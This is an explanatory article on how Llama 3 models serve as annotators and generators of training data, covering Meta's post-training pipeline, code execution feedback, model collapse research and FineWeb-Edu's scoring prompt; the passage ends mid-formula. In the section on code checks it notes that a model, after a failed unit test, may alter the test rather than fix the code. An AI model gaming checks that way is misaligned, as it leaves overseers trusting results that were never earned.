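# Llama 3 models as annotators and data generators in research

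## The Llama 3 models and what annotators and generators do

Llama 3 is a family of large language models that Meta released in four steps between April and December 2024. A large language model computes how probable each possible next piece of a text is, and it writes by repeatedly choosing a piece and adding it to the end. Llama 3 is open-weight, meaning anyone who accepts Meta's licence can download the models' parameters, or weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts), and run the models on their own computers. The training data and code are not open to download.

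Researchers use the Llama 3 models as annotators and generators, two jobs that people mostly did by hand before. An annotator labels or scores existing text, for example by marking a web page as being about cooking or a message as containing a threat. A generator writes new text to serve as data, such as thousands of maths problems with their solutions. Usually, another model is then trained on the labels or the problems, or a social scientist counts the labels and reports a trend. Any errors in the labels or problems carry over into that training or analysis.

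### Four releases

Each model's name includes its size, so "8B" means eight billion parameters. Larger models generally give better answers and cost more to run. Context length is the amount of text a model can take in at once, counted in tokens, the word fragments that the software splits text into. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technical paper by Meta's Llama Team, reports an average of 3.94 characters of English per Llama 3 token. A context of 8K tokens therefore holds about 32,000 characters, and one of 128K holds about half a million.

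| Release | Date | Sizes | Context length | Languages Meta supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (the "original Llama 3") | 18 April 2024 | 8B, 70B | 8K tokens | English |
| Llama 3.1 | 23 July 2024 | 8B, 70B, 405B | 128K tokens | English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish, Thai |
| Llama 3.2 | 25 September 2024 | 1B, 3B (text only); 11B, 90B (text and images) | 128K tokens | The same eight, for text |
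| Llama 3.3 | 6 December 2024 | 70B | 128K tokens | The same eight |

At the April launch, Meta (2024) reported that over 5% of the training text was in more than 30 languages other than English, and warned that it did not expect the same performance in these languages as in English. A study that labels Polish newspaper articles with any Llama 3 model therefore goes beyond what Meta supports, and the researchers need to test the labels in Polish. In the model card for the original release (the summary page that accompanies a model), Meta put the end of the training text at March 2023 for the 8B model and December 2023 for the 70B. The two models can therefore disagree about a text on events in autumn 2023 because of their training dates rather than their size.

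Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) lists generating training data for smaller models among the uses of the 405B model. The September release, Llama 3.2, included models small enough to fit on a phone. Its 11B and 90B models are Llama 3.1 text models with added parts for reading images. According to Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024), the company did not change the text parameters while training those parts, so on text the models should behave much like their Llama 3.1 counterparts. Llama 3.3 is available only as a 70B assistant, and the copy of its model card in PaddleNLP's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct* lists Llama 3.1 70B as the model it was built on.

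The numbering causes some confusion in research papers, because "Llama 3 70B" in a methods section can mean the April, July or December model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* uses "Llama 3" as shorthand for Llama 3.1 throughout. In 2024 Meta reported that the 405B model scored 87.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, against 85.1% for OpenAI's GPT-4, but newer models have long since overtaken the whole Llama 3 family.

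### Base models and instruct models

Meta trained each model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model receives text and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary of about 128,000. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token a little more probable. *LLMs4All* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a review of language models across academic disciplines, points out that a model learns grammar, meaning and facts this way without labelled data.

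For the 405B model, Meta repeated this over 15.6 trillion tokens, which took 3.8 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. This agrees with a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token: 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25. Roughly half of the tokens carried general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% computer code and 8% text in languages other than English. Meta trained the smaller models for far longer than would be efficient if only training compute mattered. For an 8B model, about 200 billion tokens would make the best use of that compute, but Meta continued to 15 trillion and still saw improvement. Long training suits annotation well because it improves a small model, which takes little compute to run over millions of pages.

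Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a request to rate a web page, a base model may well write another request, because questions often appear in lists. The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an instruct model, which answers requests as an assistant. Meta post-trained Llama 3.1 in six rounds, each with two main steps.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model trains on examples of requests with desired responses, and the objective is again to predict the next token, but only the tokens of the response count. The second step uses preference data, pairs of responses to the same request of which one carries the mark "better" and the other "worse". Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on these pairs without a separate reinforcement learning stage. Write x for the request, y⁺ for the better response and y⁻ for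 the worse one. DPO then minimises

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, and π₀ is the probability that the same model gave before this step began. The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that Meta set to 0.1. The expression falls when training raises the better response's probability, relative to its starting point, by more than the worse one's. Meta also added a smaller term that directly rewards a high probability for the better response, partly to stop that probability from falling along with the worse one's.

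The same pairs can train a reward model, which scores responses by how much people would prefer them. Training minimises −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where r is the score. The formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so a score of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another response to the same request. Meta used its reward model to pick the best of several candidate responses for the next round of fine-tuning.

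Annotators are nearly always instruct models, because the work consists of following a written request. Base models are more often the ones that researchers train on the resulting data.

### One page scored and one question written

Suppose a researcher wants to find web pages that explain things well. The prompt, the text given to the model, might begin: "Score the page below from 1 to 5 for how clearly it explains its subject. Reply with the number only." The page follows, say four paragraphs on why most coasts have two high tides a day. The model annotates the page by returning a score, such as "4". If the researcher can also see the probability the model assigned to each score, they can use the average to rank pages that received the same score. With probabilities of 0.30 on "3", 0.55 on "4" and 0.15 on "5", the average is 3.85, which ranks this page below another "4" with an average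 of 4.2.

To generate data, a researcher might prompt the model with "Write a word problem on division for a ten-year-old, then solve it." The model returns a problem about a baker who packs 84 rolls into bags of six, with the solution 84 ÷ 6 = 14 bags. The researcher stores the problem as the request and the solution as the desired response, which gives an SFT example that no person wrote. Sending the same prompt ten thousand times will produce many similar problems, so the pipeline has to vary its prompts and remove repeats. It also has to catch wrong solutions, because the solution is itself training data, whereas a web page given a bad score is unchanged and can be scored again.

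Training a second model on such output is called distillation. The model that produced the output is the teacher, and the one that learns from it is the student. The student can learn from finished text or from the teacher's probabilities. Meta used probabilities for its smallest models, the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2. It made them by removing parts of Llama 3.1 8B, then trained them to match the token-by-token outputs of the 8B and 70B models, as Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B* describes. This gives the student more to learn from at each step, because it receives the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary instead of one chosen token. Passing on only text or labels is simpler, and it works even when the teacher and student split text into tokens differently.

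Researchers use one kind of student, the classifier, because large annotators require too much computation to run over a whole corpus. Reading text takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so a 70B model would need about 2.1 × 10^24 operations to read 15 trillion tokens, about the size of Llama 3's own pretraining corpus. Meta reported a rate of 400 trillion operations per second for each GPU (the processor on which such models run) in its most efficient training runs. At that rate the job would take almost 1.5 million GPU-hours, more than the 1.3 million Meta used to pretrain the original 8B model. Researchers instead have the large model label a sample, train a small classifier to reproduce those labels, and run the classifier over the whole corpus. The classifier will reproduce the teacher's systematic mistakes as well as its good labels, and make some mistakes of its own.

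A model judge is a language model used as an annotator and prompted to grade or compare other models' outputs. Unlike a reward model, which learns to score from preference data, a judge follows written instructions, so a researcher can change its standard by rewriting the prompt.

### What Meta disclosed and what it kept back

Meta was fairly open about its methods. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the architecture, the number of training tokens, the data mix, and the filters that removed duplicates, adult sites and pages full of personal information. It also outlines the human preference data, in which 82% of the comparisons concerned general English, 7% coding, 5% other languages, and 6% reasoning and tool use. Raters marked how strongly they preferred one response on a four-point scale, and sometimes edited the preferred response to improve it.

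Meta did not release the data. It said that the original Llama 3's pretraining text came from "publicly available sources" and that the fine-tuning data included over 10 million human-annotated examples, but it published neither a list of the documents nor the examples. European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 3.3*, an entry in a database that records how open AI models are, describes both the pretraining and the tuning data as "nowhere disclosed or documented", and notes that Meta's public code only runs the models and does not train them. Another entry in the index finds no details at all about data in the technical paper. That seems too harsh, given the proportions and filters above, but the proportions don't show whether a particular document was in the corpus, which users of the labels often need to know.

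When Llama 3 is tested as an annotator of hostile comments on a public dataset, some of its agreement with the human labels may come from memory. If the dataset was online before the end of 2023, the model may have seen both the comments and their labels in training. Meta kept the training sets of common benchmarks out of the high-quality data it used at the very end of pretraining, but that was a small part of the pretraining data, and less common datasets may not have been excluded. The safest test uses texts that the researcher's own team has labelled and that have never been online.

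Labels such as "hostile", "clear" or "helpful" depend on someone's standard, and an instruct model's standard comes partly from Meta's raters. Without the tuning data, nobody outside Meta can check whether the raters' examples led Llama 3 to label a sarcastic comment as hostile. Researchers can still measure the model's leanings by comparing its labels with those of the people whose judgement the study is meant to capture.

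### Why researchers run the models themselves

The usual alternative in 2024 was a paid service such as OpenAI's, which processes text sent over the internet and charges by the token. For small jobs this is usually the better choice, since there is nothing to install. Running a Llama model becomes more attractive as the job grows. Ten million web pages of 1,000 tokens each make 10 billion tokens, and by the arithmetic above a 70B model needs about 970 GPU-hours to process them, or five days on a server with eight GPUs. An 8B model needs about 110 GPU-hours. Real runs will be slower, particularly when the model writes long answers, but the researcher pays for machine time instead of tokens, and a university may already own the machines. Meta cited tests by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI services, to argue that Llama models had some of the lowest costs per token in the industry.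 Meta had an interest in making that argument, and prices from 2024 are of little use to a researcher today.

Privacy matters more than cost in some projects. Hospital records or confidential interviews may not be allowed to leave the building, and a downloaded model can label them on a machine without a network connection.

Replication is another reason. A company that sells access to a model can update or withdraw it mid-study, and a second team then cannot repeat the labelling. The parameters in a downloaded file don't change, but the second team also needs the exact prompt, the settings that control how the model picks tokens, and the numerical precision.

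Downloading a model also gives access to parts of the process that a paid service tends to hide. Input to an instruct model is formatted with a chat template, which uses fixed marker tokens to show where the user's and the assistant's turns begin and end. A chat service normally adds these markers itself. Someone who runs the model can write them by hand, or leave some out to see what the model does with an incomplete conversation, and at least one way of generating data depends on leaving some out. Downloaded weights also give full access to token probabilities, which were used above to turn the "4" into a 3.85, while a service may return only a few of them or none.

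Researchers can also rent ready-to-use Llama models from cloud companies. Google Cloud's *Fully-managed Llama models* advertises that customers have no infrastructure to manage. Researchers then don't need their own hardware, but they are again sending their text to an outside company, and that company decides which settings and versions to offer. Since Llama 3.1, the licence has let developers use the outputs to improve other models, which the April licence forbade for any language model outside the Llama 3 family.

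### How much memory the models need

The main obstacle to running a model is fitting its parameters into GPU memory. The memory they need, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. Meta released the Llama 3 models with 16 bits per parameter. Quantization stores each parameter less precisely, in 8 or 4 bits, which shrinks the model in proportion.

| Bits per parameter | 8B model | 70B model | 405B model |
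|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 GB | 140 GB | 810 GB |
| 8 | 8 GB | 70 GB | 405 GB |
| 4 | 4 GB | 35 GB | 203 GB |

Meta trained the 405B model on H100 GPUs, which have 80 GB of memory each, in servers that hold eight GPUs and 640 GB in total. The 8B model fits on one H100 at any precision. The 70B model needs two H100s at 16 bits and just fits on one at 8 bits. The 405B model is too big for one server at 16 bits, so Meta ran it across two, but it fits on one server at 8 bits. NVIDIA, which makes these GPUs, fit the 4-bit version on two H200s, which have more memory. Even that equipment is expensive for a university department, which is why research projects often use the 70B model instead.

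Actual files are somewhat larger than the sizes in the table, because most methods keep some parts of the model at higher precision. The programmer Simon Willison wanted to run Llama 3.3 on a laptop with 64 GB of memory, and in *Meta AI release Llama 3.3* (2024) he pointed to a compressed file of 43 GB, or about 4.9 bits per parameter.

The text also takes up memory. For every token in its context, the model stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, in each of its layers. Based on the layer counts in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, these take about 0.13 MB per token for the 8B model, 0.33 MB for the 70B and 0.52 MB for the 405B, at 16 bits per number. A web page of 1,000 tokens therefore takes up about a third of a gigabyte in the 70B model, and a full context of 128K tokens takes 43 GB. On a single H100, the 8-bit 70B model leaves at most 10 GB free, which is enough to process about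 30 such pages at once but far too little for one document of the maximum length.

Lower precision can also change the answers. The software company Neural Magic (2024) found that an 8-bit version of the 405B base model kept 98.7% of the original's average score on a set of benchmarks. Four bits can do more damage, especially to small models. In Meta's tests on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, plain conversion to four bits lowered the 1B instruct model's score from 44.4% to 33.1% and the 3B's from 77.7% to 72.9%. When Meta trained the models further at low precision, they scored 46.5% and 77.9%, so the loss is avoidable. None of these tests measured labelling, so a team that checks its annotator against human labels at 16 bits but runs the full job at 4 bits should repeat the check at 4 bits.

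## How Meta used its own models to make Llama 3's training data

Meta used Llama models as annotators and generators while it was building Llama 3. Llama 2, the family it had released in 2023, labelled web pages for pretraining. Successive versions of Llama 3 then wrote and graded most of the examples for post-training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the most detail on code. It reports that examples from a larger model made the 8B and 70B models much better at coding, but that training the 405B model on its own output didn't help and could even make it worse. Much of the pipeline therefore catches or repairs bad examples before a model trains on them.

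### Llama 2 labels the web pages

To pick good pretraining pages from an enormous web crawl, Meta wrote down its quality requirements and had Llama 2's chat model label whether each of a sample of cleaned documents met them. Meta then used those labels to train DistilRoberta, a small language model suited to classifying text rather than generating it, and scored every document with it. DistilRoberta has about 82 million parameters, against 7 billion in the smallest Llama 2 chat model, so it needs little more than a hundredth of the computation per page.

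Meta built classifiers for code and for reasoning in the same way. It tuned the prompts so that Llama 2 would pick out mathematical deduction, reasoning in science and engineering, and code mixed with prose. It ranked documents in languages other than English with a multilingual classifier based on Llama 2. Meta also tried a filter that needed much less compute, a fastText classifier trained to recognise the sort of text Wikipedia refers to.

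Meta compared various filters experimentally, but it did not publish how often Llama 2 agreed with human readers or how often DistilRoberta agreed with Llama 2. It also described a way to test a dataset by its effect on a model, which is to train a half-pretrained 8B model on 40 billion more tokens, with 30% of the weight on the new dataset, and see whether its scores rise. In a related experiment, Meta added the training problems from GSM8K and from MATH, a harder set of competition problems, at the end of pretraining. The 8B model's scores on held-out problems improved by 24.0% and 6.4%, respectively. The 405B model's scores barely changed, so even good data written by people may do little for a model that can already solve most of the problems.

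### Keeping the best of 10 to 30 answers

In each of the six rounds of post-training, Meta collected new human comparisons and new fine-tuning examples. For each prompt from the human raters, the best model available at the time wrote 10 to 30 responses. The reward model scored them all, and Meta kept the one with the highest score, a method called rejection sampling. These responses went into the fine-tuning data for the next model, which then wrote the responses for the following round.

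The gain from sampling more responses shrinks quickly. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 responses is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 30 is about 2.0 above. Picking the top score also favours responses that the reward model overrates, and this problem grows with the number of responses.

Generating 30 answers to every prompt takes a lot of computation. Because all 30 answers share the same prompt, Meta stored the prompt's keys and values in memory once and reused them for every answer. Together with better memory management, this more than doubled the speed.

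The results also depended on sampling settings, mainly temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. A T below 1 therefore favours the most likely tokens, while a T above 1 makes unlikely ones more probable. For languages other than English, Meta at first drew temperatures at random between 0.2 and 1. High values gave more creative answers that sometimes switched into another language, and in the last round Meta used 0.6. It also checked that each answer matched the language and script of the prompt before passing it to the reward model. For tool use, such as calling a search engine, Meta saw no gain from rejection sampling and left it out.

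### Two quality scores that often disagreed

Models had written most of the data, so it contained their stylistic patterns. Early rounds produced too many emojis and exclamation marks, which Meta removed by rule. Meta also limited the share of examples with phrases such as "I'm sorry", to keep the trained model from apologising too often.

After this cleaning, Meta graded each example for quality in two ways. In the first, a reward model scored the examples, and those in the top quarter passed. In the second, Meta prompted a Llama 3 model to rate the examples, and only those with full scores passed. The model rated general English examples on a three-point scale covering accuracy, instruction following and tone, and coding examples on a two-point scale covering bugs and the user's intention.

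The two methods often disagreed. One likely reason is that a reward model's scores are comparable only within a single request, whereas a top-quarter cut-off compares scores across requests, such as a poem and an answer to a tax question. Meta kept an example if either method passed it, because this gave the best recall (the share of good examples kept) on an internal test set. If each method independently passed a quarter of the data, requiring both would keep only 6% of the examples, while accepting either would keep 44%. Accepting either also keeps bad examples that just one method passes by mistake, and Meta did not report how many there were.

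Meta also wanted hard examples. It had Llama 3 70B list the separate intentions in each prompt, on the theory that prompts with more intentions are harder. For example, "Translate this letter, shorten it and make it more polite" has three. Llama 3 also rated the difficulty of each dialogue on a three-point scale. Meta then grouped similar dialogues and scored each one by quality times difficulty. It went through each group from the highest score down, keeping only dialogues that differed enough from those already kept.

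In the final mix for general helpfulness, 53% of the examples were general English, 21% reasoning and tool use, and 15% code. Meta handled safety separately and released Llama Guard 3, a classifier for harmful text, with the models.

### From a code snippet to a tested solution

Meta generated over 2.7 million synthetic coding examples. About one million came from a process it calls execution feedback, which runs the model's code and reports any errors.

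Meta first asked Llama 3 to write programming problems, each inspired by a random snippet of real code to keep the problems varied. A snippet from a railway timetable program might lead to "Given a list of arrival times, return the latest train that arrives before a deadline."

Llama 3 then writes a solution in a given programming language. Meta found that the solutions improved when the prompt included general rules of good programming, and that having the model explain its reasoning in comments also helped.

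A parser then checks whether the code follows the grammar of the language, and a linter looks for likely mistakes without running the code, such as a variable used before it has a value. Llama 3 also writes unit tests, small programs that run the solution on known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. For example, a test might check that the function returns 9:10 when the trains are at 9:10 and 9:40 and the deadline is 9:30. The tests run in a container, an isolated environment where faulty code can do little harm.

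If the solution fails, Llama 3 receives the problem, the faulty code and the error messages, and tries again. Only dialogues that eventually pass every check enter the training data. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and then corrected, so a model can also learn from these dialogues how to fix a bug.

The checks can miss errors because the same model writes the solution and the tests. If it wrongly assumes that a train arriving exactly at 9:30 counts, it may build that assumption into both, and the code will pass. After a failed test, the model may also change the test instead of the code. Meta acknowledged that the process only approximates correctness.

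### Translating code and rebuilding it from its description

Llama 3 was better at common programming languages such as Python and C++ than at PHP or TypeScript, which had less training data. Meta had it translate programs from the common languages into the rarer ones, then checked that the translations parsed, compiled and ran. Scores for the rarer languages improved significantly on MultiPL-E, a coding benchmark that covers many languages.

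Running the code doesn't help much when the task is to explain or document it. For these tasks Meta used backtranslation, which produced about 1.2 million dialogues. Llama 3 wrote, for example, an explanation of a piece of code from the pretraining data, then tried to reconstruct the code from the explanation alone. Meta then had Llama 3 rate how faithful the reconstruction was to the original, and kept the examples with the highest scores. If an explanation fails to mention that a function skips empty entries, the rebuilt function will probably not skip them, and the comparison can expose the omission. The method is less good at catching an explanation that merely repeats the code line by line, because such an explanation is easy to turn back into code even though it is useless to a beginner.

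Meta also generated non-code training data from existing text. Few people are willing to read a very long document and write questions about it, so Meta split such documents into chunks of 8K tokens and had an earlier Llama 3 write questions and answers about single chunks. The new model then trained on those questions with the whole document as context, so a model with a short context could generate training data for one with a long context. These examples made up 0.1% of the mix, the share that worked best across short and long tasks.

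To reduce false answers, Meta had Llama 3 write a factual question about a passage from the pretraining data, answer it several times without the passage, and then judge the answers against the passage. When the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal, which Meta used as the training example. For mathematics, Meta kept step-by-step solutions that reached the known answer and used other models to remove those with faulty steps.

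### Why the 405B model gained nothing from its own code

Meta reported that, in initial experiments, training the 405B model on its own generated data did not help and could lower its performance, so Meta added execution feedback. It published no scores, dataset sizes or sampling settings for those experiments, though there is a simple mathematical reason to expect the result.

Fine-tuning on a response y to a request x adjusts the parameters in the direction that raises log π(y|x), the log-probability of that response. Suppose the responses come from the model itself, at temperature 1 and without any filter. Averaged over everything the model might write, the adjustment is

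Σ π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = Σ ∇π(y|x) = ∇ Σ π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of steepest increase, and the sums run over all possible responses. The probabilities always add up to one, so the upward pushes cancel out. A real dataset is a finite sample, so they cancel imperfectly, but only random noise remains, and nothing in the data separates right programs from wrong ones.

A larger teacher's responses come from a different and better distribution than an 8B student's own, so training on them moves the student, on average, towards the teacher.

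Filtering a model's solutions with tests can also raise the share of training data that is correct. Suppose the model solves a problem correctly 60% of the time, and its tests pass 95% of the correct solutions and 10% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 solutions, 57 correct ones and 4 wrong ones pass, so 93% of the training data is correct. The improvement comes from the information gained by running the code. Meta did not publish a comparison of the 405B model with and without this filter, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

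More recently, however, in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026), Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple fine-tuned each of six models on its own solutions to about 10,000 programming problems. They used one solution per problem and removed only empty answers and one-line stubs. All six models improved on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rose from 12.7% to 16.2% on the newer version of the test, but only from 12.7% to 13.5% on an older one. Qwen3-30B-Instruct, from the Chinese company Alibaba, gained the most, rising from 42.4% to 55.3%.

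This is consistent with the formula because Zhang and colleagues did not sample from the model's ordinary distribution. They changed the temperature and usually excluded the least likely tokens. At some points in a program only one token makes sense, such as the variable that has to follow an opening bracket, while at others there are several good options, such as a loop or a recursive function. Training on the altered samples made the model less likely to choose a wrong token where only one makes sense, and still left it several options where more than one would work. When the temperature of the original Qwen model was changed without training, its score stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%.

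Correct answers seem to have mattered surprisingly little. When the team sampled at temperature 2 without truncation, about 62% of the outputs contained no usable code, and many turned into multilingual gibberish. Training on these outputs still raised the Qwen model's score to 48.1%. So a model can get better at using abilities it already has without new information about which programs work.

The settings matter, however. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its own unfiltered solutions and found that it got worse on both code tests, as Meta had found with the 405B. They sampled at temperature 0.8, which sharpens the distribution everywhere, and this may explain the difference from the Apple result. When they kept only solutions that the model had approved in repeated checks, the best settings raised the two code scores by 4.2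 and 6.7 points. In one check, which resembles Meta's backtranslation, the model guesses the question from the solution and then compares its guess with the real question.

A larger teacher model doesn't always produce better training data either. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) used 3B, 8B and 70B Llama 3 models to rewrite web pages, then trained 1B students on mixtures of the rewritten and original text. The 8B model's pages made better training data than the 3B's, but the 70B's were no better than the 8B's and were consistently worse in one of the two rewriting styles. Rewriting a page takes less skill than solving a hard programming problem, so the 70B model's extra ability may have been of little use.

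### A strict judge that removed the hard problems

Meta could not use execution feedback on all of its coding data. Many of the answers from rejection sampling mixed prose with fragments of code, and some users had asked for pseudocode, which cannot be run. Meta used earlier versions of Llama 3 as model judges for these answers, with one point for correctness and one for style, and kept only the answers that earned both points.

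Benchmark scores fell because the filter had disproportionately removed answers to difficult prompts, which are rarely flawless. For example, if half the prompts are easy and half are hard, and 90% of the easy prompts' answers pass but only 30% of the hard ones' do, hard prompts shrink from half of the data to a quarter. The model then gets less practice on hard prompts, even though the remaining answers may be better on average.

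Meta kept its standard and revised the answers to some of the hardest prompts until they passed, and reported that this gave the best results. Lee and Liang ran into a related problem. When the model wrote only a few candidates for each question, a stricter check could leave too few examples to train on. Strict checking worked best when the model wrote eight candidates per question.

### What happens when the loop repeats

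Over six rounds, Meta trained its models partly on text from earlier models. Researchers worry that such loops lead to model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made that term widely known. The paper describes model collapse as a process in which generated data pollutes the training set of each new generation of models. Early on, a model loses rare cases, the "tails" of the distribution. Later, its output hardly resembles the original data and often has far less variety.

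Rare cases can disappear by chance during sampling. A phrase that occurs in one response out of 500 has a 13.5% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 (0.998^1000 ≈ 0.135). If the next model learns only from that sample, it may never produce the phrase, and then the phrase will be missing from the training data of every later model.

Repeatedly fitting a normal distribution to its own samples shows how variety shrinks. Suppose each round draws 100 numbers from the current distribution and fits a new one, taking as its variance the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. The sample's mean is usually closer to those numbers overall than the true mean is, so the fitted variance is on average 99% of the previous one. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99^100, or about 37% of the original. The median is lower, at about 13%, because a few runs with much higher variance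 pull up the average.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 makes the estimate correct on average, but the variance still vanishes eventually. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original value, and random rises and falls shrink the variance in the same way. Shumailov and colleagues proved that with a fixed sample size it goes to zero with probability one. Xu, He and Cheng (2025) showed in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* that increasing the sample size can prevent the damage, provided that it grows faster than in proportion to the number of rounds. If each sample is twice as large as the last, the expected squared error in the estimated mean never exceeds twice that of the first fit, whereas with samples of constant size it reaches 100 times that of the first fit after 100 rounds.

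To test what happens when language models train on earlier models' output, Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a small Meta model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation for every passage, fine-tuned the next copy only on those continuations, and repeated the process. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers instead kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly.

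The main reply is that the outcome depends on whether the old data is kept. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories and had each model write a new dataset as large as the first. Errors on test stories rose from round to round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old. They also proved a version of this for linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. The error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if each dataset replaces the last, but if the data accumulates, round i adds error only in proportion to 1/i², because each round's data is a smaller share of the pool. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the error stays bounded however many rounds are run.

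Models can lose detail even when error is bounded. In the same study, image models trained on accumulating pictures of faces still produced varied faces, but details such as glasses and accessories seemed to disappear.

Part of the dispute is over the definition of model collapse. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers, ranging from any rise in error to error that grows without limit. They argue that the most alarming predictions assume developers delete all their old data after every round, which developers don't do, but they still regard the loss of rare cases as a real threat. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) defines collapse as performing worse than the model that generated the training data, so the 405B model counts as collapsed after a single round wherever it got worse after training on its own output. *When Does Model Collapse Occur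 in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) instead compares the model with one trained on the same amount of natural data. Meta reported no such comparison, so its result can't be classified under that definition.

Researchers have not settled how much real data is needed to avoid model collapse. The survey *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites work that finds harm from even a small proportion of synthetic data, and other work that calls for a high share of real data. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the real share shrinks towards zero, but also constructs artificial cases in which collapse happens very quickly. The type of synthetic text probably matters more than a single threshold. In over 1,000 training runs, Kang and colleagues saw no sign of collapse after one round of training on rewritten web pages.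 With plenty of data, a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds original text reached the same error five to ten times faster than web text alone. Textbook-style chapters did noticeably worse on their own. A model wrote them from scratch, so they depended on what it knew rather than on information from a human author's page.

Checking the data also helps, though it has a long-run drawback. In the arithmetic experiments of *Beyond Model Collapse*, a model trained on unchecked data was worse than its generator, even with 50 times as many examples as the generator had trained on. A fairly weak check was enough to reverse this. On a scale where 0.5 is random selection and 1 is a perfect check, the new model overtook its generator at about 0.6. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied many rounds of such checking, mainly in linear regression.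 An outside verifier improved the model early on, but in the long run the model converged on the verifier's estimate of the truth, including its errors.

*Spend Wisely* (2025) found that when a reward model filtered the data, performance rose and then fell if every round used the same amount, but mostly kept rising if the amount grew each round.

Meta's training loop was much safer than the one in "AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data", where the output degenerated into lists of jackrabbits. Meta's datasets grew as the models improved, people supplied new prompts and comparisons in every round, and the reward model trained on all the comparisons collected so far. For code, error messages from the computer provided a check from outside the models. Tone and helpfulness had no such check. The reward model selected which of the 10 to 30 answers to keep, so its errors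 and the tastes of the raters it learned from had the most opportunity to build up in tone and helpfulness over the six rounds.

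## FineWeb-Edu: scoring web pages for educational value

Meta published neither the labels nor the classifiers it used to select web pages for Llama 3, so outsiders can't tell how much that step helped. In 2024 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, did the same job publicly, using a Llama 3 model where Meta had used Llama 2. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes the two resulting datasets. FineWeb contains 15 trillion tokens of English text, extracted from 96 snapshots of the web taken by Common Crawl, a non-profit archive. FineWeb-Edu is a subset of 1.3 trillion tokens that scored well for educational value.

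The original Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 460,000 pages, and a small classifier trained on those scores then scored the rest. Hugging Face released the prompt, Llama's scores, the classifier and both datasets. Several later projects reused the method in other languages or with other annotators.

### How the prompt awards points

The prompt contains an extract from a web page and five criteria, each worth one point:

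- The page has some basic information on a school subject, even if advertisements surround it.
- It deals with educational matter, though perhaps in a superficial or disorganised way, or mixed with other material.
- It is coherent, suits teaching and introduces key ideas from a school curriculum, even if it is incomplete or partly too difficult.
- It resembles a textbook chapter or tutorial at grade-school level, with plenty of content, perhaps some exercises, and little that is irrelevant.
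- It is outstanding for teaching at that level, with detailed reasoning in an easy style and nothing off the subject.

Llama has to justify its total score, from 0 to 5, in up to 100 words before giving it. The order matters because Llama then generates the score from text that already includes its reasons.

A honey shop's website might have a page with six paragraphs on how bees collect nectar, how enzymes break down the sugar in it, and how the bees fan it with their wings until it thickens. The page also has a banner offering 10% off and a list of jars for sale. It earns one point for basic information about biology, a second for covering the subject despite the sales material, and a third because the explanation is coherent and introduces ideas from school science. It has no exercises and too much advertising for a textbook chapter, so it scores 3, the minimum for FineWeb-Edu. If the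 shop cut the explanation to two sentences, the page would probably score 1 or 2 and be excluded.

Hugging Face tried several prompt formats, and this additive one worked better than a single overall rating. However, the points are less independent than they look. The second criterion describes a page with defects, so an excellent page doesn't literally meet it. In practice, the criteria work as ordered levels, each describing a better kind of page than the one before.

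Hugging Face focused the prompt on school-level knowledge to keep Llama from favouring highly technical pages, such as research paper abstracts, which explain little to readers who don't already know the field. A page can still meet the third criterion if it includes concepts too complex for grade-school pupils.

### A small model learns the scores

The classifier has two parts. The first is an embedding model, Snowflake-arctic-embed-m, which converts a text into a list of 768 numbers such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Hugging Face froze this part, meaning that training did not change it. The second part is a linear regression, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results:

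score = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₇₆₈e₇₆₈ + b

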